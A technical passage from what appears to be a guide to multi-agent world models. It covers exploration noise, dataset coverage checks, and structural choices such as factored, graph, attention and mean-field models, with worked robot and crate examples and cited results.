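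The proof assumes that intent affects the next state only through the agents' actions. For example, a driver's plan to run a yellow light affects the car only through how the driver steers, accelerates and brakes. The proof also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, without reacting to each other within the step, and that the recorded history contains everything else that links intent to the next state. Finally, every joint action in question must have some chance of occurring. The noise provides that chance in the states the agents visit.

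The assumption about history is the easiest to violate. Suppose the robots push only when they can see that the crate is empty, but the records leave out its weight. Their intent to push then indicates that the crate is empty and so easier to move, and a model trained on these records will overestimate how often a joint push moves a crate.

Noise also becomes less efficient as the team grows. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the error in evaluating a new policy scales as 1/√(Nσⁿ), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of agents. At σ = 0.2, each added agent multiplies the data needed by five, before accounting for the larger number of joint actions. The proof covers environments with finitely many states, and they treat it as rough guidance for continuous ones.

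Choosing when to add noise can reduce the amount of data needed. In tic-tac-toe, making one random move per game, at a random time, covered the positions near expert play with 49 times fewer games than making every move random. Simultaneous interactions need a different design, because several agents must depart from their usual actions in the same step. The agents could share one random draw that decides whether they all randomize in a given step, then choose their random actions independently. With a 0.2 chance of randomizing and five actions each, a particular joint action in which every agent departs from its usual action has probability 0.2 / 25 = 0.008 for two agents and 0.2 / 625 = 0.00032 for four. These probabilities are 5 and 125 times higher, respectively, than with independent noise. However, the existing proof assumes independent noise, and Ghosh and colleagues note that targeted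 noise would need a new proof.

### What improved predictions under new policies

Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents on a grid have to open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they have to reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and one has to step into a notch to let the other pass. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the next state, using data with noise strengths between 0.01 and 0.99. They then measured the networks' errors on other policies, including adversarial ones far from the expert's behaviour.

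As the noise in the training data increased, the error under adversarial policies fell by a factor of 10 to 100 in Navigation and Giveway. The main text also reports a steady fall in Two-Door, but an appendix shows no clear trend with about 84,000 recorded transitions. With about 2 million transitions, the error at the highest noise strength was roughly a tenth of the error at the lowest.

More noise was not always better. At a noise strength of 0.99, the Giveway data covered only 13% of the states in which the agents have to coordinate. When Ghosh and colleagues tested Giveway models on near-optimal play instead of adversarial play, those trained at strengths of 0.25 to 0.5 did best, and the error rose steeply at 0.99.

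The researchers also repeated Navigation with two, three and four agents. With the agents' simulated laser range readings included, models trained without noise had two or three times the error of models trained with noise at a strength of 0.5. The difference was this small because the readings were hard to predict and made up most of the total error. After the researchers removed the readings, the difference grew to as much as tenfold.

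Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a model needs an explicit causal graph showing which variables affect others. They estimated a graph from each dataset and turned it into a mask that weakens inputs without a significant link to the next state. They compared masked models with one that had no graph, and analysed 1,240 training runs in all.

These results are good evidence that varied actions mattered more than the quality of the graph, at least for small networks in these simulated tasks. Under adversarial policies, the correlation between graph error and prediction error within comparable groups reached 0.59, but it was 0.69 for the model without a graph, which could not have benefited from one. Noise had improved both the graphs and the predictions, and when its strength was held fixed, the correlation was −0.01.

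The appendices conflict on how much the mask itself helped. In one, the masked model's error is about a tenth of the graph-free model's in Giveway and Navigation at the highest noise strength. In another, which covers all 1,240 runs, the mask gives no significant gain.

The mask did help in some altered versions of Two-Door. Ghosh and colleagues stretched the room so that agents entered positions absent from the training data. The mask cut the error to 0.53 times that of the graph-free model when agents saw only part of the room, but made predictions worse when they saw all of it. When the researchers instead swapped which door was open, every model mispredicted the doors. With the mask, this mistake did not spread to the predictions about the agents, which had an error of 0.03, compared with 2.37 without the mask. The mask made no difference when they changed the movement rule so that agents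 who walked into a wall reappeared on the opposite side.

An experiment in tic-tac-toe separated the benefit of varied actions from the benefit of seeing more states. One dataset contained the same boards as the noisy data, but with only the expert's move on each. Models trained on the noisy data did better than models trained on this dataset in every comparison. A third dataset contained varied moves, but only on the few boards from the expert's game. With a mask, a model trained on it predicted most unseen moves, although it had seen almost none of the boards. Tic-tac-toe players take turns, so this experiment does not test simultaneous actions.

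### Scripts, self-play and rewards for influence

Adding noise has little downside in a simulator, but a robot that acts at random can break things. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using uniform noise outside simulation without a separate safety layer. Random actions are also unlikely to produce long joint activities, such as building a bridge from both ends.

Developers can instead script the encounters they want. In *Solaris*, Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) needed data for a video model of two-player Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build with blocks. They expected random play to be too simple and chaotic, and agents trained on rewards to behave too narrowly. So they built SolarisEngine, which runs programmed bots that coordinate through a communication layer. Each bot has a partner program that copies its movements in the real game and records what the player would see.

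The bots play 14 types of episode covering building, combat, movement and mining. In one, they build two towers and then a bridge between them. In another, one bot places blocks while the other destroys them. The dataset contains 9,240 episodes and 12.64 million frames, or 6.32 million per player. At 20 frames per second, that is about 88 hours of two-player gameplay.

Scripts guarantee that chosen interactions occur, but they also bias the data. In one script, a bot digs for ore while the other follows and places torches, so the two roles always appear together. The bots' navigation program turns the camera at up to 178 degrees per second, so fast turns are heavily over-represented. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that purely synthetic data leaves gaps in both actions and images, which limits how well their model generalizes.

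Self-play produces far more data and doesn't need a script for each encounter. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes the data used to train MIRA, a world model of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. Nexto, the strongest publicly available bot for the game, drove all four cars in 82,983 two-against-two matches. The processed data contains about 10,000 hours of play across three arenas, with a separate recording for each player. At 20 frames per second, it has more than 100 times as many joint time steps as the Minecraft dataset.

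All the play in General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science* comes from a single policy, and the technical report acknowledges that this limits the variety of behaviour. Cars compete for the ball constantly, but the records may contain few examples of a skilled player's teammate doing something foolish. The public dataset includes the game state and all four players' actions in each frame, so anyone with access can look for such gaps.

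Agents can also learn to seek out interactions. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) introduced two rewards for this. EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence) rewards an agent when its state and action help predict another agent's next state better than that other agent's own state and action do alone. EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence) also accounts for how much the interaction changes the other agent's expected reward. In one of the paper's tasks, a door stays open only while an agent stands on a switch, and both agents have to get through. Standing on the switch affects where the other agent can go, so it earns a reward before the team has solved the task.

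Unlike the synergy reward, these rewards do not require a joint outcome that differs from the agents' composed effects. One agent can influence another by opening a door for it. Wang and colleagues designed the rewards to help agents solve tasks, not to collect balanced data for a world model. Agents that find one reliable way to influence each other may neglect others.

### Recombining recorded transitions

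If two agents did not affect each other, a program can combine their records into new joint actions. Suppose robot A works in one room and robot B in another. With 100 records from each, a program can make 10,000 pairs without collecting more data. Pitis, Creager and Garg developed this idea into a method called CoDA in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020). CoDA divides each transition into parts that do not influence one another during that step, then swaps matching parts between transitions. The extra data improved reinforcement learning in tasks where objects interact only occasionally.

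Recombination is invalid exactly when the agents interact. Suppose robot A pushes a crate alone in one record, robot B pushes it alone in another, and the crate stays still in both. Splicing these records creates a false record in which both robots push and the crate does not move. CoDA checks that the parts are independent both in the original records and in the new combination, because splicing can also create an interaction that neither original contains. For example, if each robot steps into the same cell in a separate record, the spliced record puts both robots in that cell. If CoDA estimates independence with a learned model, any interaction that the model misses can put false examples in the training data.

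Even when it works perfectly, recombination produces only cases without an interaction. These cases can help a model learn that two robots in separate rooms do not affect each other, but not what happens when the robots push together for the first time.

AnyGoal shows a similar divide in tests on new combinations of familiar states and actions. To rule out problems with interpreting images, Nam and colleagues gave some models the true positions of the objects. They trained these models on the block-pushing task, then tested them on moving around the block without touching it. One-step prediction error was 1.2 to 1.3 times its original level, and a planner using the models succeeded in at least 99% of trials. When the agent had to push the block into a new arrangement, the error rose by a factor of 70 to 476, and planning success fell from around 90% to between 54% and 71%.

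These are single-agent tasks, but the difficulty is the same as for several agents. A model can often combine effects it learned separately when an object moves freely, but when an agent touches an object, the effect of its action depends on the details of the contact. Nam and colleagues point out that the data may need to cover only the combinations of variables that jointly affect each outcome. For the crate, the data must include different combinations of the two robots' pushes, but the colour of a door in another room does not matter.

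### Checking coverage before training

The number of hours or frames reveals little about whether a dataset contains the necessary interactions. A developer can check this more directly before training:

1. List the interactions that the model has to predict. For each one, write down which agents and objects take part, which states allow it, and what outcome to measure. For the crate, the relevant states have both robots beside it and free space in front of it.

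2. Find those states in the records and count each joint action, including those in which only one agent acts. Count separate encounters rather than frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a joint action is missing, the data alone cannot show what it does. If it is merely rare, use its frequency to estimate how much more data the model needs.

3. Test whether the agents' actions vary independently. Train a simple classifier to predict each agent's action from the state and the other agents' actions, and test it on encounters that it has not seen. If it is almost always right, the data contain little evidence to separate that agent's effect from the others'.

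4. Compare the records with the situations in which the model will be used. Nam and colleagues first check that each variable stays within its familiar range. They then estimate how densely the training data cover each full combination of state and action, and set a threshold that 99% of the training examples exceed. The share of new examples above the threshold shows how familiar the combinations are. With several agents, the calculation has to include everyone's actions. A smooth density estimate can hide a missing joint action, so this check does not replace the counts.

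5. Collect the missing cases deliberately. In a simulator, place the agents in the relevant states and draw their joint actions at random, or write a script if the interaction takes many steps. Then repeat the counts, and keep some of the new encounters out of the training data for testing.

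## Choosing whose actions each prediction depends on

If each agent has 5 possible actions, 5 agents have 3,125 joint actions and 10 agents have 9,765,625. A million recorded steps with 10 agents can contain at most about a tenth of the joint actions, even if every step starts from the same state. But most things in an environment do not depend on every agent. If at most 3 agents can affect a crate, only 5³ = 125 combinations of actions matter for predicting where it goes, and a recorded step is useful whatever the other 7 agents were doing.

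A neural network can take the actions of ten agents, with five possible actions each, as 50 inputs, one for each agent and action. It does not store a row for each joint action, so its size need not grow exponentially with the number of agents. But it must still predict the results of joint actions that are missing from the data, such as robots pushing together when the data only includes each one pushing alone. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence*, note that learned approximations struggle to capture complex interactions between agents without overfitting or failing to generalise.

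A developer can reduce the number of unseen combinations by deciding in advance which actions each prediction may use. Two examples show what each choice leaves out: the crate that moves only when two robots push it, and the empty cell that neither robot enters if both try.

### Separate local models

The cheapest choice gives each agent its own model:

P(oᵢ′ | oᵢ, aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is agent i's observation and aᵢ is its action. Each model covers only 5 actions, however many agents there are. If B acts half the time, A's model predicts a 0.5 chance that A moves the crate or enters the empty cell, whatever B is about to do.

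Some models take the neighbours' states as input but not their actions. In *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave each agent a model that takes the states of nearby agents and the agent's own action. Training controllers for connected vehicles and traffic lights with these models took less real experience than model-free methods did. Leaving out the neighbours' actions may work for a line of cars, because a car's speed changes little in one step, but it does not work for the crate, because B stands in the same place whether or not it is about to push.

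Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, also average over the other agents' behaviour, but they control how the data for that average are generated. They restart a simulator from a recorded state, try each of one agent's actions, and let the other agents respond according to policies sampled from a collection. A model learns the average consequences, such as progress on the task and the closest approach to another agent. They combined this model with an ordinary local model to guide agents that shared no information while learning. Over 30 training runs on each of three simulated games, Tag, Spread and Adversary, these agents beat the best comparable method by 10.67, 6.46 and 0.33 normalised points respectively. The restarts remove the influence of the agent's own habits from the data, but the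 model still does not predict separately what happens if B pushes and if B stands still.

*Puzzle it Out* (2026) predicts each agent's next observation, then reconstructs the whole environment's state from these predictions. When two robots both see a crate, their overlapping views can help correct a mistake about it. But if each local model uses only its own robot's action, it predicts a 0.5 chance that the crate moves when its robot pushes. The reconstruction step then has to infer from the two predictions that both robots pushed.

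### One model of the joint action

A centralised model takes everyone's actions and predicts the whole next state, and usually the reward r as well:

P(s′, r | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

This form can represent any interaction, including the crate, the blocked cell and effects that need three or more agents. An early deep-learning example is MAMBPO (multi-agent model-based policy optimisation), published in 2021. It predicts the next joint observation and the reward from the current joint observation and joint action, then trains the agents on these predictions. In two simulated multi-robot tasks, it performed about as well as a model-free method while using far fewer real samples. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, notes that most centralised model-based methods reused single-agent techniques without using the structure of multi-agent problems.

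Giving a model every agent's current action does not make up for missing history. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021) gives an example in which predicting the next observation requires at least 10 past joint observations and actions, so MAMBPO's inputs are insufficient.

A centralised model can also learn connections that don't exist if the agents always act together in the data. *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* describes a related problem in latent states, where combining information from different agents often creates spurious correlations between them.

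### Factored dynamics

A factored model splits the next state into components and predicts each from its own short list of inputs, called its parents:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′[1] | parents of 1) × … × P_K(s′[K] | parents of K)

The parents of the crate's next position must include both robots' actions, both robots' positions and the crate's current position. In the blocked-cell example, the parents of each robot's next position must include both robots' actions. With these parents, the model can represent both rules exactly. Without B's action, the model predicts an average over what B did.

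Limiting which agents each prediction depends on can greatly reduce the number of input combinations a model has to handle. Suppose each of ten robots has 10 possible positions and 5 actions. Together they have 50¹⁰ combinations of positions and actions, or about 98 quadrillion. If each robot's next position depends only on its own position and action and those of two neighbours, the prediction for each robot has 50³ = 125,000 input combinations, and the ten predictions have 1.25 million in total.

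Researchers have proved that this structure reduces the data a learner needs. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) gave the first near-optimal bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy, for factored Markov decision processes (MDPs), where an MDP is the single-agent version of a Markov game. Its learner has to know the parents in advance. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best earlier results need a number of samples proportional to the sum of the component sizes. Its method can make that number proportional to the size of the largest component instead, because one sample can provide information about several components. In the ten-robot example, this reduces the number from 1.25 million to 125,000, before multiplying both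 by the same factors for accuracy and planning horizon.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Lu and colleagues assume that the learner can sample the next state for any state and joint action, which may be possible with a simulator but not with a fixed set of recordings. Their method also works when the factorisation is only approximate. The developer can then leave out a weak parent to reduce the number of samples needed, but doing so causes an error that no amount of data removes.

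Some well-known results factor the state but not the joint action. The parameter count in *Bilinear Classes* (2021) multiplies every component's size by the number of joint actions, which for ten agents is still 9,765,625. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) proves that learning a factored model can need exponentially fewer samples than model-free methods, again with known parents, but its bound grows with the square of the number of actions. The model has to factor the joint action too to be useful with many agents. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) uses a definition that allows this, and its learner does not need to know the parents in advance. The size of the learner's problem grows polynomially with the number of variables but exponentially with the number of parents each variable may have.

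### Message passing on a graph

In a graph model, each agent or object is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if one can directly affect the other. The model computes a message for each edge, adds up the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node:

mⱼᵢ = φ(xⱼ, aⱼ, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = ψ(xᵢ, aᵢ, Σ mⱼᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the state of node i, mⱼᵢ is the message from j to i, and φ and ψ are neural networks, with φ shared by all edges and ψ by all nodes. Objects have no action of their own. Because all edges share φ, training on an encounter between robots 1 and 2 also helps the model predict an encounter between robots 8 and 9.

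Although each message involves only two nodes, the model can represent interactions among larger groups. Each robot next to the crate can send a message of 1 if it pushes and 0 if it doesn't. The crate's node adds these messages, and ψ can learn that the crate moves only if the total is at least 2. Similarly, three attackers can each send 4 damage to an enemy with 10 health, and ψ can learn that the enemy dies at a total of 12. This works because ψ is nonlinear, and the model could not represent either rule if ψ only added the messages to the crate's position.

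The number of message rounds also limits whose actions a prediction can depend on. If an edge connects robots A and B, one round is enough for A's update to use B's attempt to enter the cell. If they are connected only through a node for the cell, B's action reaches that node in the first round and A in the second, so a model with one round per time step would miss the conflict.

Interaction Networks (2016) used this design to predict the motion of physical objects. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026) notes that these networks took the graph as input, so someone had to supply the edges. Neural Relational Inference (2018) inferred the type of each edge from recorded movement, including whether there was an edge. Relational Forward Models (2018) applied graph networks to games with several agents to predict what the agents would do next.

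Later models distinguish between kinds of relation. *Embodied Graph* (2026) has separate edge types for agent-agent, agent-object and object-object pairs, so it can learn one rule for a robot pushing a crate and another for two robots blocking each other.

The computation needed for message passing grows with the number of edges. Ten agents have 90 directed edges if every agent affects every other, but only 30 if each has 3 neighbours. For 100 agents, the numbers are 9,900 and 300. *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025), a survey of multi-agent world models, describes a graph model that uses its parameters more efficiently than all-to-all designs. However, only 3 of the 27 learned multi-agent systems in the survey's classification use graph designs, while 11 use all-to-all communication.

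### Attention across agents

An attention layer chooses the strength of each connection from the current situation. Agent i computes a weight for every agent j, and the weights add up to 1. Its update then uses the weighted average of what the agents send:

update for i = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from agent j's state and action. The developer does not have to specify the edges, because the model can learn to give B a large weight when B is next to A and a weight near zero when B is in another room.

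Averaging over agents can discard how many there are. Suppose a model predicts a crate's motion by giving equal weight to every robot beside it. One robot pushing alone and two pushing together then produce the same average, although it takes two to move the crate. If the number of robots varies, the model needs some way to represent it, such as an extra input that gives the number nearby.

Full attention compares every agent with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of agents. Video models need a lot of computation for this because each agent's view already contains many image pieces. *Gamma-World* (2026), a video model designed for more than two players, instead passes information between agents through a compact shared state. This substantially reduces computation time as agents are added, but any information from one player's view that is needed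 to predict another's has to fit through the shared state.

### Mean-field models

A mean-field model replaces the other agents' actions with their average:

P(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ā)

Here ā lists the fraction of the other agents that take each action. With ten agents and five actions each, ā can take 715 values. Agent i's own five actions bring the total to 3,575 combinations, compared with 9,765,625 joint actions.

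The average of the other agents' actions is enough when only the number of agents taking each action matters. For the three attackers, agent 1's action and the fraction of its teammates that fire predict exactly whether the enemy dies. For ten robots and several crates, the average is not enough because it also matters which robot takes each action. The average does not show whether any of the robots that push are pushing the same crate as agent i, or whether the robot that steps forward is the one facing agent i across the empty cell.

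*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes M³-UCRL, a method that learns models of mean-field dynamics and trains its policy only on data those models generate. Averaging over nearby agents instead of all agents would preserve more of the interactions. If B is the only other robot beside the crate, the local average is B's action. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides some theoretical support for a local approach. In its networked setting, the value of a policy at one location depends less on agents that are farther away.

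The table compares the six choices for 10 agents with 5 actions each. For the factored and graph models, it assumes that at most 3 agents affect each prediction.

| Structure | Action combinations per prediction | Crate that needs two pushes | Cell that two robots try to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 5 | Averages over the partner's push | Averages over the other robot's move |
| Joint | 9,765,625 | Can represent it | Can represent it |
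| Factored | 125 | Can represent it if both robots are parents | Can represent it if both robots are parents |
| Graph | 125 | Can represent it if both robots have edges to the crate | Can represent it with an edge between the robots or enough message rounds |
| Attention | Up to 9,765,625 | Can represent it if the model can count pushes | Can represent it |
| Mean-field | 3,575 | Loses which crate the others push | Loses which robot steps forward |

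### Fixed and changing graphs

Two robots affect each other when they meet in a doorway, but not when they are in separate rooms. A fixed graph needs an edge between every pair of robots that could ever meet. In an open arena that may be every pair, so the graph rules out no dependencies. A state-dependent graph adds an edge only when the two robots could interact in the current state.

*Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how often dependencies disappear in eight simulated tasks with a single robot. The researchers recorded a million steps per task and used the simulator to calculate how much a small change in each current variable or action would alter each variable in the next state. If that effect is always zero, the graph can leave out the corresponding edge.

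Such permanent gaps were rare. In four tasks, no sensitivity between state variables stayed at zero throughout the data, and in the other four, between 5% and 19% did. Many more were zero part of the time, often depending on contact. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, more sensitivities were zero while the object spun freely than while the finger pushed it. Permanent gaps may be more common between separate agents, which are usually less closely connected than the parts of one robot, but contact should matter for agents too.

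An ordinary neural network did not learn this structure. Pandaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict the next state, and it had far fewer near-zero sensitivities than the simulator. This remained true when they also trained it on the correct sensitivities. Penalising all sensitivities produced more zeros but worse predictions. Penalising only those that should have been zero did not make predictions worse, but this requires knowing in advance which ones those are.

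*SPARTAN* (2024) learns a state-dependent graph by penalising attention between objects, so that the model keeps only the connections it needs for accurate predictions. In its tests, the model needed fewer examples than earlier object-based models to adapt to changed dynamics, and irrelevant objects affected it less. *World-as-Graph* (2026) builds a new graph of relations as a scene changes. During training it hides some objects, chosen by how central they are or how much their surroundings have changed, and the model has to recover them from related objects and history.

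If the graph leaves out the edge from B to the crate, the model averages over B's pushes just as a local model does, and more data won't help. An unnecessary edge makes the model harder to train and lets it learn false connections, which enough data with independently varying actions can correct. Pandaram and colleagues also warn that overly strong sparsity assumptions can block important interactions.

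A common rule is to connect agents within a certain distance of each other. This works for collisions, but it fails if an agent standing on a switch holds open a door on the other side of the building. A graph learned from data can also miss connections. If the data contains 10,000 steps with two agents in separate rooms and none where they meet in the doorway, it provides no evidence for an edge between them.

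### Different experts for different kinds of contact

A mixture-of-experts model contains several prediction networks and a router that decides how much to use each one:

prediction = g₁(z) f₁(z) + … + g_K(z) f_K(z)

Here z is an encoding of the situation, f₁ to f_K are the experts, and g₁ to g_K are the router's weights. One expert could learn how robots move through open space, and another could learn how a crate responds to contact. Training on one kind of movement can then leave what the model has learned about the other unchanged.

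*MoRE* (2026), a model for robots that handle objects, uses one expert at a time. Different experts cover different cases, such as rigid or soft objects, and grasping or pushing. A router selects an expert at each step of a rollout, so the model can switch experts when a robot first touches something.

*Learning and Planning Multi-Agent Tasks via an MoE-based World Model* applies the idea to several agents. Its model, M3W, shares knowledge between tasks with similar dynamics, such as opening and closing a door, and separates tasks with different dynamics, such as opening a door and catching an object. The paper reports that M3W performed better and needed fewer samples than existing methods on 14 tasks with two robot hands and 24 tasks with simulated bodies controlled by several agents. This is evidence that experts help one model learn many tasks, but not that they separate the interactions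 within a task, because M3W divides the work among its experts by task similarity.

The choice of inputs still matters when a model uses experts. If the router receives only A's action, it cannot switch to the expert for a joint push when B starts pushing too. Choosing the wrong expert may also cause large errors. For example, an expert trained only on free movement may predict that a robot passes through a crate.

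### How far an agent's influence travels

Even if agents affect only their neighbours directly, their influence can spread through a network over time. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, studied when a learner can safely ignore distant agents. They assume that the environment factors along a fixed graph:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s₁′ | neighbours' states, a₁) × … × P(sₙ′ | neighbours' states, aₙ)

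An agent counts as its own neighbour and chooses its action based on its own state, so influence travels one connection, or hop, per time step. An agent κ + 1 hops away cannot affect agent i's reward for the first κ + 1 steps.

The result concerns the Q-function, which is the total reward an agent can expect after a given state and joint action. Later rewards count for less, because the learner multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In the form given by Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, changing the states and actions of everyone more than κ hops away changes agent i's Q-function by at most:

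r̄ / (1 − γ) × γ^(κ + 1)

Here r̄ is the largest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the Q-function cannot exceed 10. Ignoring agents more than 5 hops away may change it by up to 5.3, and ignoring those more than 20 hops away by up to 1.1. The learner has to include agents up to 43 hops away to guarantee an error below 1% of the maximum, or up to 458 hops away if γ = 0.99. Influence may fade much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

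The theorem's bound falls with distance because the learner discounts late rewards, so distant agents can still affect the state. In a row of dominoes where each one knocks over the next, the first has a full effect on the hundredth, only later. A world model that ignores agents more than 5 hops away may therefore be adequate for estimating discounted rewards but wrong about the state after 100 steps.

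According to *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024), the bound holds if rewards have an upper limit and each agent acts only on its own state and its neighbours' states. A radio broadcast to all agents would break the second condition, because it could change everyone's actions at once. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows an agent's policy to depend on distant agents, provided the dependence weakens polynomially with distance, which is slower than exponential decay.

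Without discounting, locality needs a different condition. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses one that limits how strongly each agent's next state depends on its neighbours' current states. It measures this dependence with a coefficient between 0 and 1 for each pair, and an agent's coefficients must add up to less than 1. Blocking violates this condition because, when A tries to enter a cell, whether it moves depends entirely on whether B is there, which gives this pair alone a coefficient of 1.

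Qu and colleagues' basic formula leaves out the neighbours' actions, so it cannot represent conflicts between simultaneous actions. They say they did this only to simplify the presentation, and that their analysis extends to neighbours' actions. One of their own examples, a wireless network, needs this extension. When two users transmit to the same access point at the same time, neither message gets through, just as neither robot enters the cell. A model that uses the simpler formula would average over this conflict.

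Liang and colleagues reduce the inputs further. For each agent, their method learns which of the neighbours' variables can eventually affect its reward and ignores the rest. For a traffic light, it might keep the length of a neighbouring queue but ignore the colours of the cars in it. The error is guaranteed to be at most twice the original bound.

### Sampling the agents' next states together

A model can take everyone's actions as input and still sample the agents' next states separately. The factored formula does this if each agent's position is its own component, because it multiplies the components' probabilities. Given the current state and the joint action, A's next position is then independent of B's.

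Separate sampling causes no error when the joint action determines the outcome. But when a coin toss lets one of two robots into a cell, as in the earlier example, it gives an impossible result half the time. If ten pairs of robots each meet at a different doorway, all ten results will be possible in only about one sample in a thousand, even though every robot's individual probability is correct.

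One way to avoid this is to sample the winner once and use it in both predictions. Another is to predict A's and B's positions as a single component, which Lu and colleagues' definition allows because a component can contain more than one variable. This needs no extra parents, but the model has to assign a probability to every pair of positions. A third way is to predict A's next state first and then use the result to predict B's.

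Scoring each agent's prediction separately cannot show whether the predictions fit together. *Beyond Static Graph World Models* (2026), which introduces a model for graphs whose connections change, therefore scores the distribution of the whole next state, including the nodes and their connections. It also scores each part separately, which helps show whether an error comes from the parts or from how they fit together.

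### Choosing a structure

The right structure depends on how many agents can affect the same thing, how often they do so, and whether the data contain enough examples. The group sizes in this guide are rough judgements, not measured thresholds.

| Agents | Contact between them | Data | Structure to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | None that affects the predictions | Any amount | Local models |
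| 2 to 4 | Frequent | Most joint actions in the important states | One joint model |
| 2 to 4 | Limited to a few known objects | Little | Factored model with known parents |
| 5 to 20 | Occasional, mostly between nearby agents | Moderate, including separate encounters | Graph that changes with the state, with shared objects as nodes |
| 5 to 20 | Frequent, or with unknown partners | Large and varied | Attention, through a shared state if full attention is too expensive |
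| Hundreds | Dense, with interchangeable agents | Many samples of different crowd sizes | Mean-field model with local averages |

The same environment may require several of these methods. In a warehouse with 200 robots, for example, a model may predict congestion in the aisles from the average action of nearby robots, but when two robots lift a shelf, it needs graph edges connecting them to the shelf and to each other. If the robots also do very different tasks, separate experts may help, provided that the router receives the actions of every agent involved.

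If a developer is unsure whether an edge is necessary, including it is usually safer, because the model can learn from data to ignore an unnecessary edge but can't make up for a missing one. The developer can also train a comparison model that uses all the actions, then test both models on encounters left out of training. If the comparison model predicts joint pushes better, the graph is probably missing an edge. If the graph model does better, the comparison model probably has too little data to learn which actions it can ignore.

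## Adding the agents' actions one at a time

A model can take in the agents' actions one at a time rather than all at once, narrowing down the next state with each one. Suppose each of the three attackers fires independently with probability 0.5, and the enemy dies only if all three fire. Before the model receives any action, the enemy has a 1/8 chance of dying. If agent 1 fires, the chance rises to 1/4. If agent 2 also fires, it rises to 1/2, and agent 3's action then determines whether the enemy dies.

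Learning a single action can make the outcome harder to predict, since an event with a 1/2 chance is more uncertain than one with a 1/8 chance. But on average, learning another action never adds uncertainty. Averaged over all the choices the attackers might make, the uncertainty falls from 0.54 bits to 0.41 after the first action, 0.25 after the second and zero after the third.

### An exact sequential model

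The simplest exact method keeps a record, h, of everything the model has received so far:

h₀ = s

hₖ = (hₖ₋₁, aₖ)

s′ ~ P(s′ | hₙ)

The record starts as the current state, and each step adds one agent's action. The model samples the next state only after the last step, when the record contains the whole joint action. It can therefore represent any joint dynamics, and it can process the agents in any order as long as the record shows which agent took each action.

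A learned model can compress the record. For the three attackers, it only needs to keep the total damage so far, and for the crate that needs two pushes, the number of pushes so far. With ten robots around a crate and five actions each, each step handles at most 10 possible counts and 5 actions, or 50 combinations, compared with 9,765,625 joint actions. However, the model has to learn what to keep. If it discards something that matters only in combination with a later action, later steps cannot recover it.

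### One action per denoising step

*Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIMA, a world model built around revealing the agents' actions one at a time. DIMA predicts the state of the whole environment with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise of varying strength to real examples, and a neural network called a denoiser learns to recover the originals. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing some noise each time. If a noisy input could have come from several originals, a denoiser trained to minimize squared error outputs their average, weighted by how likely each is. In a world model, the denoiser also receives the current state and the agents' actions, and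 the example it generates is the next state.

A conventional diffusion world model gives the denoiser the full joint action at every step, but DIMA gives it only one agent's action. With two agents, the program could remove part of the noise using agent 2's action and the rest using agent 1's. Zhang and colleagues' Assumption 1 is that the environment's dynamics can be split up this way:

P(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = p(xₙ) × p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, aₙ, s) × … × p(x₀ | x₁, a₁, s)

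Here x₀ is the next state, xₙ is almost pure noise, and the states in between are versions of the next state with less noise the closer they are to x₀. Unlike the exact method, this formula keeps no record of earlier actions. Agent 2's action can affect the last step only through the partly denoised state, x₁.

Zhang and colleagues use this assumption to derive a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the real next state. The main part of the bound measures how well each denoising step reverses the added noise. For Gaussian noise, this part reduces to a squared error.

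The agents act simultaneously, so the order in which the model receives their actions should not change its prediction. The training loss therefore averages over every possible order. In a random order, each agent is equally likely to come at any given step, so the program can simply pick an agent at random:

loss = average of ‖D(x, σ, s, aₖ) − s′‖²

For each training example, the program picks a noise strength σ and an agent k. It adds noise to the recorded next state s′ to get x, and the denoiser D learns to recover s′ from x together with the current state and agent k's action. Because the program trains each step separately, the number of denoising steps need not match the number of agents. DIMA uses four steps for two agents and one step per agent for larger teams.

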